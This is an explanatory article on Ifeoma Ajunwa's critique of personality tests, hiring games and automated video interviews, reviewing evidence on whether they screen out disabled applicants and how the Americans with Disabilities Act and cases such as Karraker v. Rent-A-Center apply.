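# Ifeoma Ajunwa on personality tests, AI hiring tools and disability discrimination

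## What does Ifeoma Ajunwa say about personality tests in hiring?

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a US law professor who writes about technology at work, argues in *The Quantified Worker* (2023) that personality tests in hiring may violate medical privacy laws. These tests are questionnaires that score job applicants on traits such as emotional stability or agreeableness. She also argues that they make possible discrimination against people with mental illness and people who are neuro-atypical, meaning that their minds work differently from most, as in autism. According to a Deloitte report cited in *Gen Alpha may never have to write a résumé* (Burleigh, 2025), about 80% of Fortune 500 companies use personality tests.

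Ajunwa trained as a lawyer and a sociologist. She has a doctorate in sociology from Columbia University, according to *Ifeoma Ajunwa, J.D., Ph.D* (2016), from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC). She has testified twice before the EEOC, which enforces federal employment discrimination law. An older Data & Society profile, *Ifeoma Ajunwa*, lists her as a tenured associate professor at Cornell University's school of industrial and labor relations. She later held a tenured post at the University of North Carolina, and Emory University recruited her from there, according to Emory Law's *Ifeoma Ajunwa*. She joined Emory in July 2023 and is now the Asa Griggs Candler Professor of Law and the founding director of its AI and Future of Work Program.

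Ajunwa became interested in hiring software by accident. For her dissertation she interviewed people who had left prison and were looking for work, and many of them told her "I hate computers." In Reimagining the Internet's *What's the answer when workplace surveillance creeps into the home?*, she explains that the reason was not a lack of computer skills, as she had first assumed. Store managers sent these applicants away to apply online, and then nobody replied. They had taken classes in how to interview but never got an interview. A gap in employment, or a ticked box for a conviction or even an arrest, could end an application before any manager saw it.

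### How an online application filters people

An application of this kind starts with a form. Some end there, and others add one or more further stages. In *Testimony of Dr. Ifeoma Ajunwa*, a January 2023 statement to the EEOC, Ajunwa describes a man in Massachusetts who could not finish an application because the drop-down menu for his graduation year offered only recent years. She and a co-author, Daniel Greene, had a similar problem when they tried to apply for a part-time job at a major retailer. The form would not go through unless the applicant declared unlimited availability. She says most such systems keep no record of the failed attempt.

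A personality test may come next. One that drew a lot of attention in 2025 comes from Paradox.ai, which sells recruiting software. 404 Media's *Service Jobs Now Require Bizarre Personality Test From AI Company* describes the version taken by applicants to the restaurant chain Olive Garden. Applicants are told to "go with your gut and answer honestly" and that there is no one right answer. They then see pictures of Ash, a blue humanoid alien who represents them in each scene. They respond to more than 60 of these slides, Burleigh reports, and their responses produce scores on five traits.

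Two of those traits, agreeableness and emotional stability, belong to the Big Five, the common model of personality, whose other traits are openness, conscientiousness and extraversion. (Psychologists often score emotional stability in reverse and call it neuroticism.) One FedEx applicant read in their results that they "tolerate mediocre work from others," and thought the scores were wrong. McDonald's is also a Paradox client, but Paradox sells other recruiting tools, and Burleigh warns that not every client necessarily uses the test.

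A test like this need not involve AI, however its maker describes itself. A fixed key that adds or subtracts points for each answer can produce five trait scores, and employers were giving personality tests decades before they had machine learning. In its guidance on hiring software and disability, the EEOC listed programs that compute a "job fit" score from a game or a more traditional test, and wrote only that such software "may include AI." Ajunwa's objections to the questionnaires do not depend on AI either, since they concern what the answers reveal and whom the scores exclude.

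Some employers instead use a gamified assessment, a short computer game scored on data such as reaction times and choices. The best-known vendor is Pymetrics, which two neuroscientists founded in 2013 to take bias out of hiring. Wang and Hance (2019) explain in *Can Game-Based A.I. Recruitment Tools Replace Resumes?* that, instead of a résumé, the recruiter sees the cognitive and behavioral traits that the games are meant to measure.

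The applicant may then have an automated video interview, which is recorded without a human interviewer. Ajunwa described one to Hendrix (2023) in *Ifeoma Ajunwa on the Quantified Worker*. The applicant sits alone and looks into the camera, which counts as eye contact. Questions appear as text on the screen, usually with a time limit for each answer. Software often grades the recording. Kameswaran, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Surveilling Suitability*, a study of job seekers with disabilities, that employers increasingly use these interviews.

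A cut-off determines what happens to the scores. Ajunwa, drawing on Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction*, compares the sorting to a traffic light. A person will look at the green applications and might look at the yellow ones. Nobody looks at the red ones, and in her account the system does not keep them. She told Reimagining the Internet that everyone in the red group could be a woman or a member of a minority, and the employer would not know. She did not mention disability there, but the point applies to it at least as well, because few applicants state a disability on a form.

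An applicant can also face the same vendor's cut-off at more than one employer. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers that all used one vendor's algorithms. General (2026), in *AI hiring tool disproportionately screened out Asian applicants, study finds*, identifies the vendor as Pymetrics, which Harver now owns. More applicants were rejected everywhere they applied than would be expected if the employers had decided independently. The published findings concern race and repeated rejection, and do not show how disabled applicants fared.

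### Worker quantification

Ajunwa calls the wider trend "worker quantification", the reduction of a worker to data points. She traces it to scientific management, which the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor promoted around 1900. Taylor measured the work itself, watching and timing people on the job and breaking each job into small standard tasks. Henry Ford went further and set up a Sociological Department, whose detectives visited workers at home and checked whether they drank or gambled.

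In Ajunwa's view, employers can now measure more about workers, and for longer, than they could then. A phone or wristband can track how workers sleep at home, which a man with a clipboard could not do. Employers now collect data on workers' daily keystrokes and emails, and on their health through workplace wellness programs. In her summary of the book, Ajunwa says personality tests also quantify "the worker's mental state."

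That is a strong description of a questionnaire about getting along with colleagues, and test makers would describe it differently. Ryne Sherman, the chief science officer of Hogan Assessments, which sells personality tests, told Burleigh that employers want any extra information that gives them an edge, since small gains across a whole workforce can add up to a large one. Whether the tests deliver that gain is an empirical question, but even a test that predicts performance well could collect information that an employer has no right to, and Ajunwa's legal argument starts from this point.

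### Two claims about personality tests

In chapter 4 of her 2023 book, *Personality Job Tests*, Ajunwa argues that personality tests in hiring may violate medical privacy laws and that they allow proxy discrimination against neuro-atypical candidates and people with mental illness. The two claims need separate treatment because a test could violate privacy laws without allowing discrimination, or the reverse.

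The privacy claim is that a questionnaire can give an employer medical information while appearing to ask about character, if the answers reveal a psychiatric condition. US law, chiefly the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA), restricts what an employer may ask about an applicant's health. On this view, the harm occurs when the applicant answers, and it remains even if the employer hires the applicant. Ajunwa has long had this concern. Data & Society's *US EEOC Public Meeting on Big Data in the Workplace* (2016) reproduces her first testimony to the EEOC, where she introduced herself as the author of papers on worker privacy "with an emphasis on health law and genetic discrimination."

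The discrimination claim concerns proxy discrimination, which means turning away members of a protected group through a measure correlated with membership in it. In Ajunwa's favorite example, a lawyer auditing a hiring system asked which two variables were most relevant in it, and the answer was the name "Jared" and having played lacrosse in high school. Neither variable is race or sex, but most men called Jared are white, and lacrosse is a sport of well-funded schools in affluent neighborhoods. A personality trait could be a proxy for disability in the same way. For instance, a test that rewards sociability might give many autistic applicants low marks even if it contains no questions about health.

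One can test the privacy claim by reading the questions and considering what a truthful answer would reveal. Testing the discrimination claim requires scores and hiring decisions for people with and without the condition, which are much harder to get than the questions.

Ajunwa's book opens with a day in the life of an imagined "quantified worker," who had to take a personality test to get her job. The test included a question about how many times a day she smiles and another that read, "Do you find yourself feeling sad for no reason?"

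The question about sadness is close to what a doctor might ask, because persistent low mood is a central symptom of depression. An applicant with depression who answers truthfully gives the employer a hint of the illness and probably loses points for emotional stability as well, so a single item can raise both of Ajunwa's concerns. Plenty of people without any disorder sometimes feel sad for no reason, so one "yes" is far from a diagnosis, though a series of such items would come closer.

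The question about smiling is a weaker example of a medical inquiry. A low number might reflect depression, but it might equally reflect temperament or upbringing. Ajunwa told Hendrix that a Russian may find an American's huge smile suspicious. The question works better as an example of a proxy, because it could lower the scores of several kinds of people for reasons that have little to do with most jobs.

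The scene is fictional and names no actual test, so it illustrates a mechanism but is not evidence of how common such items are. There is some evidence that real employers use questionable tests on a large scale. *Essential Work*, a study of digital hiring by the US nonprofit Upturn, found major employers using "troubling personality tests" alongside newer technology. The best-known individual case is that of Kyle Behm, an applicant with bipolar disorder who failed such a test.

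Outside the book, Ajunwa has said less about these topics than one might expect. Her 2023 testimony to the EEOC covers race, sex and age, but not personality tests or disability. *Automated Video Interviewing as the New Phrenology* (Ajunwa, 2021) emphasizes racial minorities. Her more recent work is mostly about other subjects. One article, summarized in the Berkman Klein Center's *AI and Captured Capital* (2025), returns to how firms turn workers' experience into data and discusses what legal redress workers might have. The Center's list of her publications and appearances, which runs to October 2026, has no title about personality tests since 2024.

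It has none about hiring games either, and Ajunwa did not discuss games in the 2023 testimony or in her interviews with Hendrix and Reimagining the Internet. These sources give no basis for attributing a view on gamified assessments to her. Her argument about questionnaires does not automatically apply to games. A game that measures reaction time does not ask about mood, so one would have to show separately that reaction time reveals a disability or is a proxy for one.

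### Video interviews, phrenology and disability

She has been much more outspoken about automated video interviews. In the 2023 testimony she likened them to phrenology, the discredited practice of reading character from the shape of the skull, and said they should be banned. In her view, both assume that outward physical signs reveal what a person is like. The standard for a good candidate comes from existing employees, who are not a random sample and may not be representative. The software then judges everyone by that standard, although people differ by culture and sex in how they express emotion.

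The comparison to phrenology is strongest for software that grades faces or posture. HireVue, a leading vendor, once claimed to infer traits such as trustworthiness from movements of the brow and lips. It says it has stopped analyzing faces, though Ajunwa points out that no federal law keeps other vendors from doing so. The comparison is harder to defend for a system that scores only the words of an answer. Written personality tests don't analyze the body at all, so extending the comparison to them requires a further argument about whether their questions measure what they are meant to.

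Ajunwa testified that the use of automated video interviews rose to 86% of organizations in 2020. However, the survey she cites, by the research firm Gartner, counted "virtual interviews," which would also include ordinary video calls with a recruiter.

Ajunwa's most specific remarks on disability, in the conversation with Hendrix, are cautious. She said there is "some argument" that the ADA can apply, and gave three examples. An autistic applicant may have trouble maintaining eye contact with a camera for a whole interview. Some systems take account of how still a person sits, and people with certain neurodegenerative diseases cannot sit still, though this need not affect their work. A blind applicant cannot read questions that appear only as text. The imagined applicant in Ajunwa's book satisfies the machine by gripping a pencil to keep her hands still and never looking to the side, which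 is an unpleasant effort for her and would be impossible for some disabled applicants.

Ajunwa advises disabled applicants that they have a right under the ADA to request reasonable accommodation, meaning a change to the procedure that lets them take part. This would help the blind applicant most directly, since the obstacle is obvious and someone can read the questions aloud. Problems with eye contact and stillness are harder to address, because the applicant gets through the interview without any visible problem and loses points afterward. Many of the candidates Ajunwa met in her research did not know that software would evaluate their recordings, and people in that position would hardly know to ask for accommodation.

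## Do personality tests and hiring games screen out disabled applicants?

In 2012 Kyle Behm applied online for hourly jobs at seven large US companies. He had held similar jobs before and knew someone at his local Kroger supermarket, but by his account all seven turned him down. About 18 months earlier he had been diagnosed with bipolar disorder, a mental illness in which periods of depression alternate with abnormally high mood. Behm told The Wall Street Journal for *Are workplace personality tests fair?* that, according to a Kroger employee, he was rejected because he had scored "red" on the personality test, which indicated that he might ignore customers if he was upset or angry.

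The Kroger test had about 80 personality items. Applicants marked how far they agreed with statements such as "You are always cheerful" and "You have no big worries." Behm knew he could have given more agreeable answers, but he thought lying was unethical. In a documentary quoted in The Irish Times' *It's unfair that by answering honestly I was excluded from work*, he said customer service had taught him to keep his feelings separate from the job.

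Other employers used similar items. RadioShack asked applicants whether they agreed with the statement "Over the course of the day, I can experience many mood ..." A McDonald's test included an item about how long it takes to feel happy again after something very bad happens, although a spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company did not use personality questions to assess qualifications.

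Behm's father Roland, a retired lawyer, contacted all seven companies. Most denied any fault but suggested that they could find Kyle a job if he took no legal action. The Behms instead filed discrimination charges with the EEOC against Finish Line, Home Depot, Kroger, Lowe's, PetSmart, Walgreens and Yum Brands. The EEOC added the charges against Kroger and PetSmart to an existing investigation of personality tests.

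Kroger's test had been under investigation since 2007 because of an earlier applicant, Vicky Sandy, who has hearing and speech impairments. She scored 40%, according to Good Morning America. Her results described her as less likely than other applicants to "listen carefully, understand and remember," and suggested that the interviewer listen for "clear enunciation." Her case is better evidence than Behm's in one respect, because Kroger itself stated in court documents that it had rejected her partly because of her low score.

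Several of the companies later changed their procedures. By 2014 Kroger's test had only 12 personality statements. In December 2017 Lowe's announced that it had worked with the Bazelon Center, a mental health law organization, to change its online screening so that people with mental health disabilities could more readily be considered. Home Depot now tells applicants with intellectual and developmental disabilities that they can ask to skip its online assessment, according to The Arc's *The Home Depot Collaborates With Disability Community to Enhance Employment Access*.

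These changes are concessions, and none is a finding that a test discriminated. Behm's account includes only one score, which he heard about from an employee, and doesn't explain why the other six companies rejected him. But PetSmart used the same vendor's test as Kroger, so the same honest answers may have led both companies to reject him.

### How a cut-off magnifies a difference in scores

A modest difference between two groups' average scores can become a large difference in who gets through. Ken Lahti of the test vendor CEB told The Wall Street Journal that automated tests can remove the "least qualified" 30% of applicants before an employer looks at a résumé. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an employer does this with a single score for emotional stability, and that scores follow a bell curve. The cut-off then lies about half a standard deviation below the average. (The standard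 deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.)

Suppose also that applicants with a certain condition score one standard deviation lower on average, with the same spread. The cut-off is then about half a standard deviation above their average, so only about 32% of them pass, compared with 70% of applicants in general.

Some employers reject far more than 30% of applicants. Aon, one of the largest test vendors, has advertised that one client screened out 62%, according to the *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) that the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sent to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The table applies the same arithmetic to both pass rates.

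| Group's average, in standard deviations below the general average | Share passing if 70% pass in general | Share passing if 38% pass in general |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 63% | 31% |
| 0.5 | 51% | 21% |
| 1.0 | 32% | 10% |

With the stricter cut-off and the largest gap, applicants in general are about four times as likely to pass as members of the group. The gaps in the table are assumed, not measured in people with depression or anxiety. Many employers also combine scores for several traits, so a high score for conscientiousness could make up for a low one for emotional stability.

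### Do disabled applicants get lower scores?

The main reason to expect disabled applicants to score lower on personality questionnaires is the content of the questions. In its complaint, the ACLU says Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, measures traits that are "close proxies" for autism, depression and anxiety. An autistic applicant who took the test in 2023 recalled three of its statements, which Daily Dot published. One was "I tend to avoid large groups of people," another was about not knowing why you get angry, and the third was about having difficulty telling how someone feels from their face. Law360 reported that some of the questions match items in the Autism Spectrum Quotient, a common self-assessment for autism.

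This resemblance matters because researchers build autism questionnaires from items that autistic and non-autistic people tend to answer differently. The same items in a hiring test should also produce different answers, whatever the employer intends. How much that lowers an autistic applicant's result depends on the job and on how the vendor scores the answers, so it can't be determined from the questions alone.

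*Screening Out Neurodiversity*, a philosophical paper, starts with Lydia X. Z. Brown, an autistic disability advocate who applied for many jobs without getting one. Brown suspected that a personality test might have been one reason, or that employers had sensed something unusual without knowing about the autism. The paper concludes that the concern is warranted and then considers whether such screening is just. Brown never learned why the employers said no, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the concern than as evidence for it.

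Test makers reply that personality tests are among the fairest tools an employer can use. Talogy, another vendor, claims that personality inventories show "the smallest group differences" of many selection procedures, and warns that workplaces would become less diverse if employers stopped using them. However, the examples it gives are about gender and ethnicity. The Wall Street Journal reported that vendors had studied race and gender but that "little work has been done on disabilities." Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil rights and technology nonprofit, made much the same criticism to Law360 after the ACLU filed its complaint.

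Small differences in personality test scores by race or sex are weak evidence about how the tests affect people with mental illness. Questions about emotional stability overlap with symptoms of mental illness, and there is no similar overlap for race or sex. Psychologists dispute whether an ordinary personality test can reveal a mental disorder, but a group can score lower on average even if the test doesn't diagnose anyone in it.

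The evidence on games is more direct, and some of it favors the vendors. *Examining the Use of Game-Based Assessments for Hiring Autistic Job Seekers* (Willis, Powell-Rudy and colleagues, 2021) compared 263 autistic job seekers with 323 people from the general population who had applied for similar graduate jobs. Each person played two short games made by HireVue, the video interview company. Everyone played a game in which they found matching patterns among moving grids. For the other game, they either tapped a sequence of highlighted numbers from memory and added them up, or repeated strings of digits or letters.

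On the pair with the adding game, the two groups scored almost the same on a scale from zero to five, with averages of 2.84 for the autistic group and 2.81 for the others. On the pair with the digit strings, the autistic group averaged 2.53 and the others 2.65, a difference of 0.22 standard deviations that was borderline statistically significant. Willis and colleagues considered the gap too small to cause problems at the cut-offs employers typically use.

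The autistic group's scores were also more spread out, which puts more people below a low cut-off. If the scores follow a bell curve, a cut-off that passes 70% of the general group would pass about 59% of the autistic group on the pair with the digit strings, and about 67% on the other pair. Both losses are much smaller than in the example with a gap of one standard deviation, but the loss of about 11 percentage points on the digit-string pair is not negligible. HireVue's *Hiring in a neurodiverse world* told customers that autistic candidates generally "scored the same," which is a stronger claim than the published result supports.

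Willis worked for HireVue, and the paper describes the study's limits. All the autistic participants had a degree or were finishing one. The sample was large enough to reliably detect a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations, but detecting a gap of 0.23 would have taken around 600 people per group. The games also measured abilities on which autistic people were least likely to differ. In a meta-analysis that Willis and colleagues cite, the gap ranged from 0.23 standard deviations for working memory to 1.09 for theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel. They say their results do not extend to games that measure personality or emotional intelligence.

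One study of autistic graduates is limited evidence, even for purely cognitive tasks. *Slow but Steady*, a study of more than 900 autistic and non-autistic adults, describes recent findings on such tasks as "quite mixed" and suggests that small samples and differences in age and IQ may be partly responsible. Results may also differ for another vendor's games. Aon's own research on gridChallenge, its cognitive game, found lower average scores for non-white test takers. ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024) lists as unknown whether anyone has analyzed the game's effect on disabled people.

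*Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), a CDT study of 17 people with a range of disabilities, reports much less favorable results. Eleven participants had sought or were likely to seek hourly jobs, and six were lawyers or law students. They tried up to eight assessments on two test preparation sites and then discussed the experience in an interview. Nine could not complete at least one assessment because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. The worst results came from a mental arithmetic game that required players to click on moving equations. Seven participants could not finish it, and nine others scored below the fifth percentile.

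The study had no comparison group of non-disabled people, but a percentile already compares a person with other test takers. We would expect about one of 17 typical people to score below the fifth percentile. The strength of this evidence depends on whom the sites used as the comparison and on how closely their tests match those that employers buy, which Luria and colleagues could not confirm.

Many of the failures had little to do with the abilities the tests were supposed to measure. Most of the blind and low-vision participants found that their screen readers, which turn text into speech, could not interpret the assessments. One blind participant completed a balloon-inflating game only by running text recognition on the screen and simulating mouse clicks. A person with a cognitive disability described pages so crowded that the important content was hard to find.

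A vendor could remove many of these barriers with better design or another format, but that would not help someone like Behm, who could read every question and lost points for his answers. It might not help with the study's emotional intelligence test either, in which participants named the emotion in a photograph of a face. The 15 who finished it averaged 31.2 out of 100. An autistic participant objected that many autistic people rely on social context to judge feelings, and a photograph leaves that out.

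### Do employers hire fewer of them?

Lower scores lead to fewer jobs only if employers act on them, and there is little evidence on whether they do. HireVue's autistic participants took the games as part of an application, but nobody used the results to screen them out. The participants in the CDT study were not applying for a job. The pymetrics study by Bommasani and colleagues covered real applications, but it did not cover how disabled applicants fared.

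Aon has made one direct claim about outcomes, according to the ACLU: in describing a case study, it said that candidates who reported disabilities had a "similar pass rate" to those who did not. That would count against the proxy argument if it held for people with autism or depression who took ADEPT-15. But a single pass rate for everyone who reports a disability combines people whom a personality test would hardly affect, such as most wheelchair users, with people whom it might affect a great deal. It also leaves out applicants who, like Behm, do not disclose their condition.

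The courts may produce better evidence. In late 2023 the ACLU filed charges with the EEOC on behalf of a biracial autistic applicant, against Aon and an employer that used its tests. In December 2025 Dustin Jones, who appears to be that applicant, brought a class action in Illinois against Aon and MarketStar, an outsourced sales company. According to Jones's *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar*, MarketStar required ADEPT-15 and gridChallenge for all its US openings and automatically rejected or downgraded applicants who scored too low, often before anyone read their résumés.

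The EEOC had dismissed Jones's charge and notified him that he could sue. According to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), the agency had told its offices in September 2025 to close every investigation based on disparate impact, the theory that a neutral practice harms one group more than others. Jones had 90 days to sue after receiving the notice, so the timing would fit, but it does not show that the agency dropped his case because of that instruction. The possibility that it did makes the dismissal poor evidence that Aon's tests are fair.

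Jones's account of the evidence has a weak point. He alleges that Aon's technical documents show score gaps that disadvantage applicants with mental health disabilities, but also that Aon "has never studied" whether the tests harm applicants with autism, depression or anxiety. If nobody compared the scores of people with and without these conditions, the documents can show at most that the test measures traits associated with the conditions. His lawyers may still get Aon and MarketStar to hand over actual scores and hiring decisions, which outside researchers rarely see.

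### Does the score predict the work?

An employer could accept that a test excludes more people with depression and still defend it as a good guide to who will do the job well. David Scarborough, who helped create the test Kroger used, makes this defense in the documentary about Behm. He says that steering people away from jobs they are less likely to do well in does them a favor, "even though it doesn't feel like a favor."

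Industrial psychologists disagree about how well personality predicts performance. Deniz Ones of the University of Minnesota told The Wall Street Journal that the tests have some predictive value and that a conscientiousness score, for example, gives some indication of work ethic. Fred Morgeson of Michigan State University thought the link was "much lower than the field has led us to believe." Academic studies had found that any single trait is at most weakly related to performance.

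Employers had mixed experiences with the tests. Xerox reported that tests had reduced turnover in some customer-service jobs, but the supplier's chief executive said personality was only a small part of the test. Whole Foods stopped using personality tests in 2007 after managers noticed that people who passed sometimes lacked basic food preparation skills.

A test that predicts job performance only weakly can be worth money to an employer and still reject many capable people in a group with low scores. In the earlier example, 70% of applicants in general pass but only 32% of the group do, because the group's average score is one standard deviation lower. If the correlation between score and job performance is 0.2 for everyone, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, the group's expected performance is only 0.2 standard deviations lower. About 63% of its members would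 then do the job at least as well as the top 70% of applicants in general, and the test would turn away roughly half of these capable people or more.

Some of the difference between two scores may reflect candor or coaching instead of character, which further complicates the prediction. Behm could have claimed to be always cheerful, and a program in New York prepares low-income job seekers for personality tests. Scores also need to be reliable, meaning that the same person would get a similar result on another day. Reliability is a particular concern with bipolar disorder, because a person might answer questions about mood quite differently during a depressive episode than a few months later.

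Cognitive games have a stronger claim to predict job performance, and Willis and colleagues rely on that claim when they recommend the games. More recent research has weakened it. Luria and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Sackett and colleagues reporting that psychologists had for decades substantially overestimated how well cognitive tests predict ratings of job performance. One participant in the CDT study, a lawyer with a brain injury who takes depositions and argues motions in court, scored in the fourth percentile on one of the games. This suggests that a score can badly misjudge an individual, though one case is not enough to show that the game has no predictive value.

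Outsiders can rarely check any of this for a particular test. Vendors treat their scoring formulas as trade secrets, and Kronos, which administered Kroger's test, opposed the EEOC's efforts to obtain its internal validity studies. Even a vendor would need performance records for low scorers with bipolar disorder to learn whether its scores predict how well people with the condition work, and an employer that rejects everyone in the red group never collects those records.

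## When does a hiring test violate the Americans with Disabilities Act?

Title I of the ADA bars employers with 15 or more employees from discriminating against a qualified person on the basis of disability, including in how they test applicants. The main provision is 42 U.S.C. 12112, officially published on govinfo as *Discrimination*. An employer can violate it by using a test to seek medical information before a job offer, by using a test that screens out disabled people without good reason, or by denying a disabled applicant a fair way to take a test. One test can lead to all three claims, and the employer's defense is different for each.

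### Medical questions before a job offer

Before offering someone a job, an employer may not conduct a medical examination, ask whether the applicant has a disability or ask how severe it is. The ADA allows questions about whether the applicant can do the work, but it makes no exception at this stage for useful medical questions. *The ADA and AI* (2022), the EEOC's guidance on hiring software, explains that an employer can break this rule even if the applicant has no disability. This supports Ajunwa's view that the harm to privacy does not depend on who gets the job.

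After making a job offer, an employer may require a medical examination if all new employees in the same kind of job take one and the employer keeps the results confidential and in separate medical files.

Many personality questions touch on health without mentioning it, so the EEOC considers whether a question is likely to elicit information about a disability. In 1995 guidance, the EEOC said an employer may ask whether an applicant drinks alcohol but not how much, because the amount is likely to reveal alcoholism. In the 2022 document, it said that asking whether friends describe the applicant as "generally optimistic" is not a disability-related inquiry, even if the answer has some connection to a mental health diagnosis. The question in Ajunwa's book about feeling sad for no reason falls somewhere between the question about optimism and the one about how much someone drinks.

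### Karraker v. Rent-A-Center

The leading decision on personality tests is *Karraker v. Rent-A-Center*, which the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit issued in 2005. Brothers Steven, Michael and Christopher Karraker worked for Rent-A-Center, a chain that rents out furniture and appliances. To get a promotion, an employee had to take nine tests, which included 502 questions from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI). One of the true-or-false statements was "My soul sometimes leaves my body." Clinicians use the MMPI to help diagnose psychiatric disorders, and its scales include depression, paranoia and mania.

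The company scored all the tests together and refused to consider anyone with more than 12 "weighted deviations," so the MMPI alone could disqualify someone from promotion. All three brothers exceeded the limit and sued on behalf of employees at 106 Illinois stores. Both sides agreed that the pre-offer rule applied, because the tests were for people seeking new positions. Rent-A-Center did not argue that the MMPI was job-related, so the main question was whether it was a medical examination.

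Rent-A-Center argued that it had used the MMPI only to measure personality traits. It said the depression scale picked up the low mood anyone might have after losing their keys or watching their baseball team lose. No psychologist had interpreted the results. The trial court also found that the company had used a "vocational" scoring method, which a clinical psychologist said focused more on traits than on diagnosis. The court ruled for Rent-A-Center.

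The appeals court reversed that ruling. The judges asked why a company would refuse to promote someone for feeling sad on the day of the test. They reasoned that either the MMPI was a very poor predictor of who would make a good manager, or it measured more than a passing mood.

The court also thought the scoring method made little practical difference. It accepted the psychologist's statement that a high score on the paranoia scale does not by itself diagnose a disorder, but reasoned that someone with paranoid personality disorder would probably score high and could lose any chance of promotion as a result. It held that the MMPI was a medical examination because it was designed at least partly to reveal mental illness and because its use hurt the job prospects of people with mental disabilities.

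The decision binds federal trial courts only in Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin. The Eighth Circuit, which covers several other Midwestern states, has taken a different approach to the MMPI. *The ADA and Personality Testing* (2008), a post about the split by the law journal MTTLR, concludes that the Seventh Circuit was right.

### What counts as a medical examination

In its 1995 guidance, the EEOC lists eight factors for deciding whether a test is medical and says that one may be enough. The table shows how they apply to a typical Big Five questionnaire and to a game that measures reaction time.

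| Factor | Big Five questionnaire | Reaction-time game |
|---|---|---|
| Does a health professional, or someone trained by one, give the test? | Usually not | Usually not |
| Does such a person interpret the results? | Usually not | Usually not |
| Is the purpose of its design to reveal an impairment or state of health? | Usually not, but some items on emotional stability come close | Depends on where the task came from |
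| Is the employer trying to learn about the applicant's health? | Usually not | Usually not |
| Is it invasive, like a blood test? | No | No |
| Does it measure the body's response to a task, as opposed to performance of the task? | No | Probably not |
| Is a medical setting the normal place for it? | No | No, but clinics use similar tasks |
| Does it require medical equipment? | No | No |

An ordinary Big Five test has few of the features on this list that suggest a medical examination. The Seventh Circuit's version of the list in *Karraker* has only seven factors and omits the one about what the employer is trying to learn. That factor would have helped Rent-A-Center, which said it was interested only in personality traits.

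The EEOC's examples suggest that the game's measure of reaction time is not medical, though someone could argue that it is because reaction time is a fact about the nervous system. In one example, a messenger service may test whether applicants can run a mile in 15 minutes, but the test becomes medical if the employer then takes their heart rate. Timing a click is more like timing the run. The answer could change if the game also used a camera to estimate the player's pulse.

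The origin of the game matters too. If a vendor adapted a task that clinicians use to detect attention disorders, an applicant could argue, as the Karrakers did, that the game is not a test of traits just because it is called one. The EEOC's 2022 document would make this argument easier, because it says that a tool that "could be used to identify an applicant's medical conditions" is unlawful before a job offer. Taken literally, this could cover a game even if the employer never looks for a condition in the data. But the document lacks the force of law, and its example about optimism suggests a narrower reading.

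### Normal and abnormal personality

Psychologists disagree about whether Big Five tests will continue to count as non-medical. In 2019, Melson-Silimon and colleagues argued that the distinction between normal and abnormal personality was breaking down. Psychiatry's main diagnostic manual now includes an alternative model that describes personality disorders partly as extreme traits. The model's "negative affectivity," for example, closely resembles very high neuroticism, and its "detachment" resembles very low extraversion.

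This could matter legally because the EEOC's 1995 guidance treats a psychological test as medical if it provides evidence that would lead to identifying a mental disorder. If clinicians diagnose a disorder from where someone falls on the same traits employers measure, an ordinary personality score could count as such evidence.

Winterberg and colleagues reply that the designer's intent determines whether a test is a medical examination. On this view, a questionnaire written to predict job performance does not become a medical examination just because psychiatrists later find the traits it measures useful. They have some support from the EEOC's guidance, which says that a test is not medical if it is "designed and used to measure only" things such as honesty, tastes and habits.

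Winterberg and colleagues have the better reading of current law for an ordinary Big Five test. The court in *Karraker* relied on the MMPI's design as well as its effects, and a typical hiring questionnaire resembles the MMPI only in its effects. But an intent to measure personality does not always protect a test. Rent-A-Center's stated purpose did not protect it, and a vendor whose items closely match a clinical questionnaire would have trouble showing that its design had nothing to do with diagnosis. The reported overlap between Aon's test and an autism questionnaire could therefore matter.

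Ajunwa's privacy claim is therefore well supported for clinical inventories such as the MMPI. It is also plausible for the personality tests that most applicants take, but the EEOC's examples mostly count against it there.

### Which medical privacy laws apply?

Ajunwa refers to medical privacy laws in the plural, but the main relevant federal rule is the ADA's limits on medical questions. The best-known health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, applies to health care providers and insurers and generally doesn't cover an employer's own hiring test. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act would apply if a test included questions about illness in the applicant's family, but a Big Five test normally doesn't.

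The Karrakers also brought an Illinois privacy claim for public disclosure of private facts, and lost. Rent-A-Center kept the results in personnel files in a cabinet that it locked at night. Someone might have seen them there or in the fax machine, but the brothers had only vague evidence that anyone had disclosed their results.

The ADA's confidentiality rules are stricter. According to the EEOC's 1995 guidance, an employer may not keep medical information in an ordinary personnel file, and must keep the information confidential even if it never hires the applicant. But these rules cover only medical information, so if a personality test is not a medical examination, an employer can usually treat a low score for emotional stability like any other test result.

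### Tests that screen out disabled applicants

A test that complies with the medical rule can still be unlawful under section 12112(b)(6) if it screens out "an individual with a disability or a class of individuals with disabilities." Under the EEOC's reading, the applicant has to show that a disability lowered their result and that they lost a job opportunity because of it. They must also be able to do the essential work, with a reasonable accommodation if they need one. They don't have to show that the employer meant to exclude anyone.

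The employer then has a defense if it can show that its use of the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Under Section 12113, the defense also requires that the applicant be unable to perform as required even with a reasonable accommodation.

The two rules treat the optimism question differently. The EEOC does not consider it a medical inquiry, but an applicant with major depression who loses the job because of a negative answer may have a valid screen-out claim. This is close to what Ajunwa means by proxy discrimination, and her second claim has a firmer basis in the ADA than her first. But a proxy is not automatically unlawful. If a sales job really requires approaching strangers all day, an employer may be able to justify a sociability test that excludes autistic applicants at a higher rate than others.

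Even a test that is valid in general may not give an employer a complete defense. The EEOC describes an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder who scores low on ability to ignore distractions. The score might correctly predict trouble in a noisy office, but the applicant might do the job well at a quiet workstation or with noise-cancelling headphones. Rejecting the applicant over this score could be unlawful, because the test measured performance under conditions that the employer might have to change.

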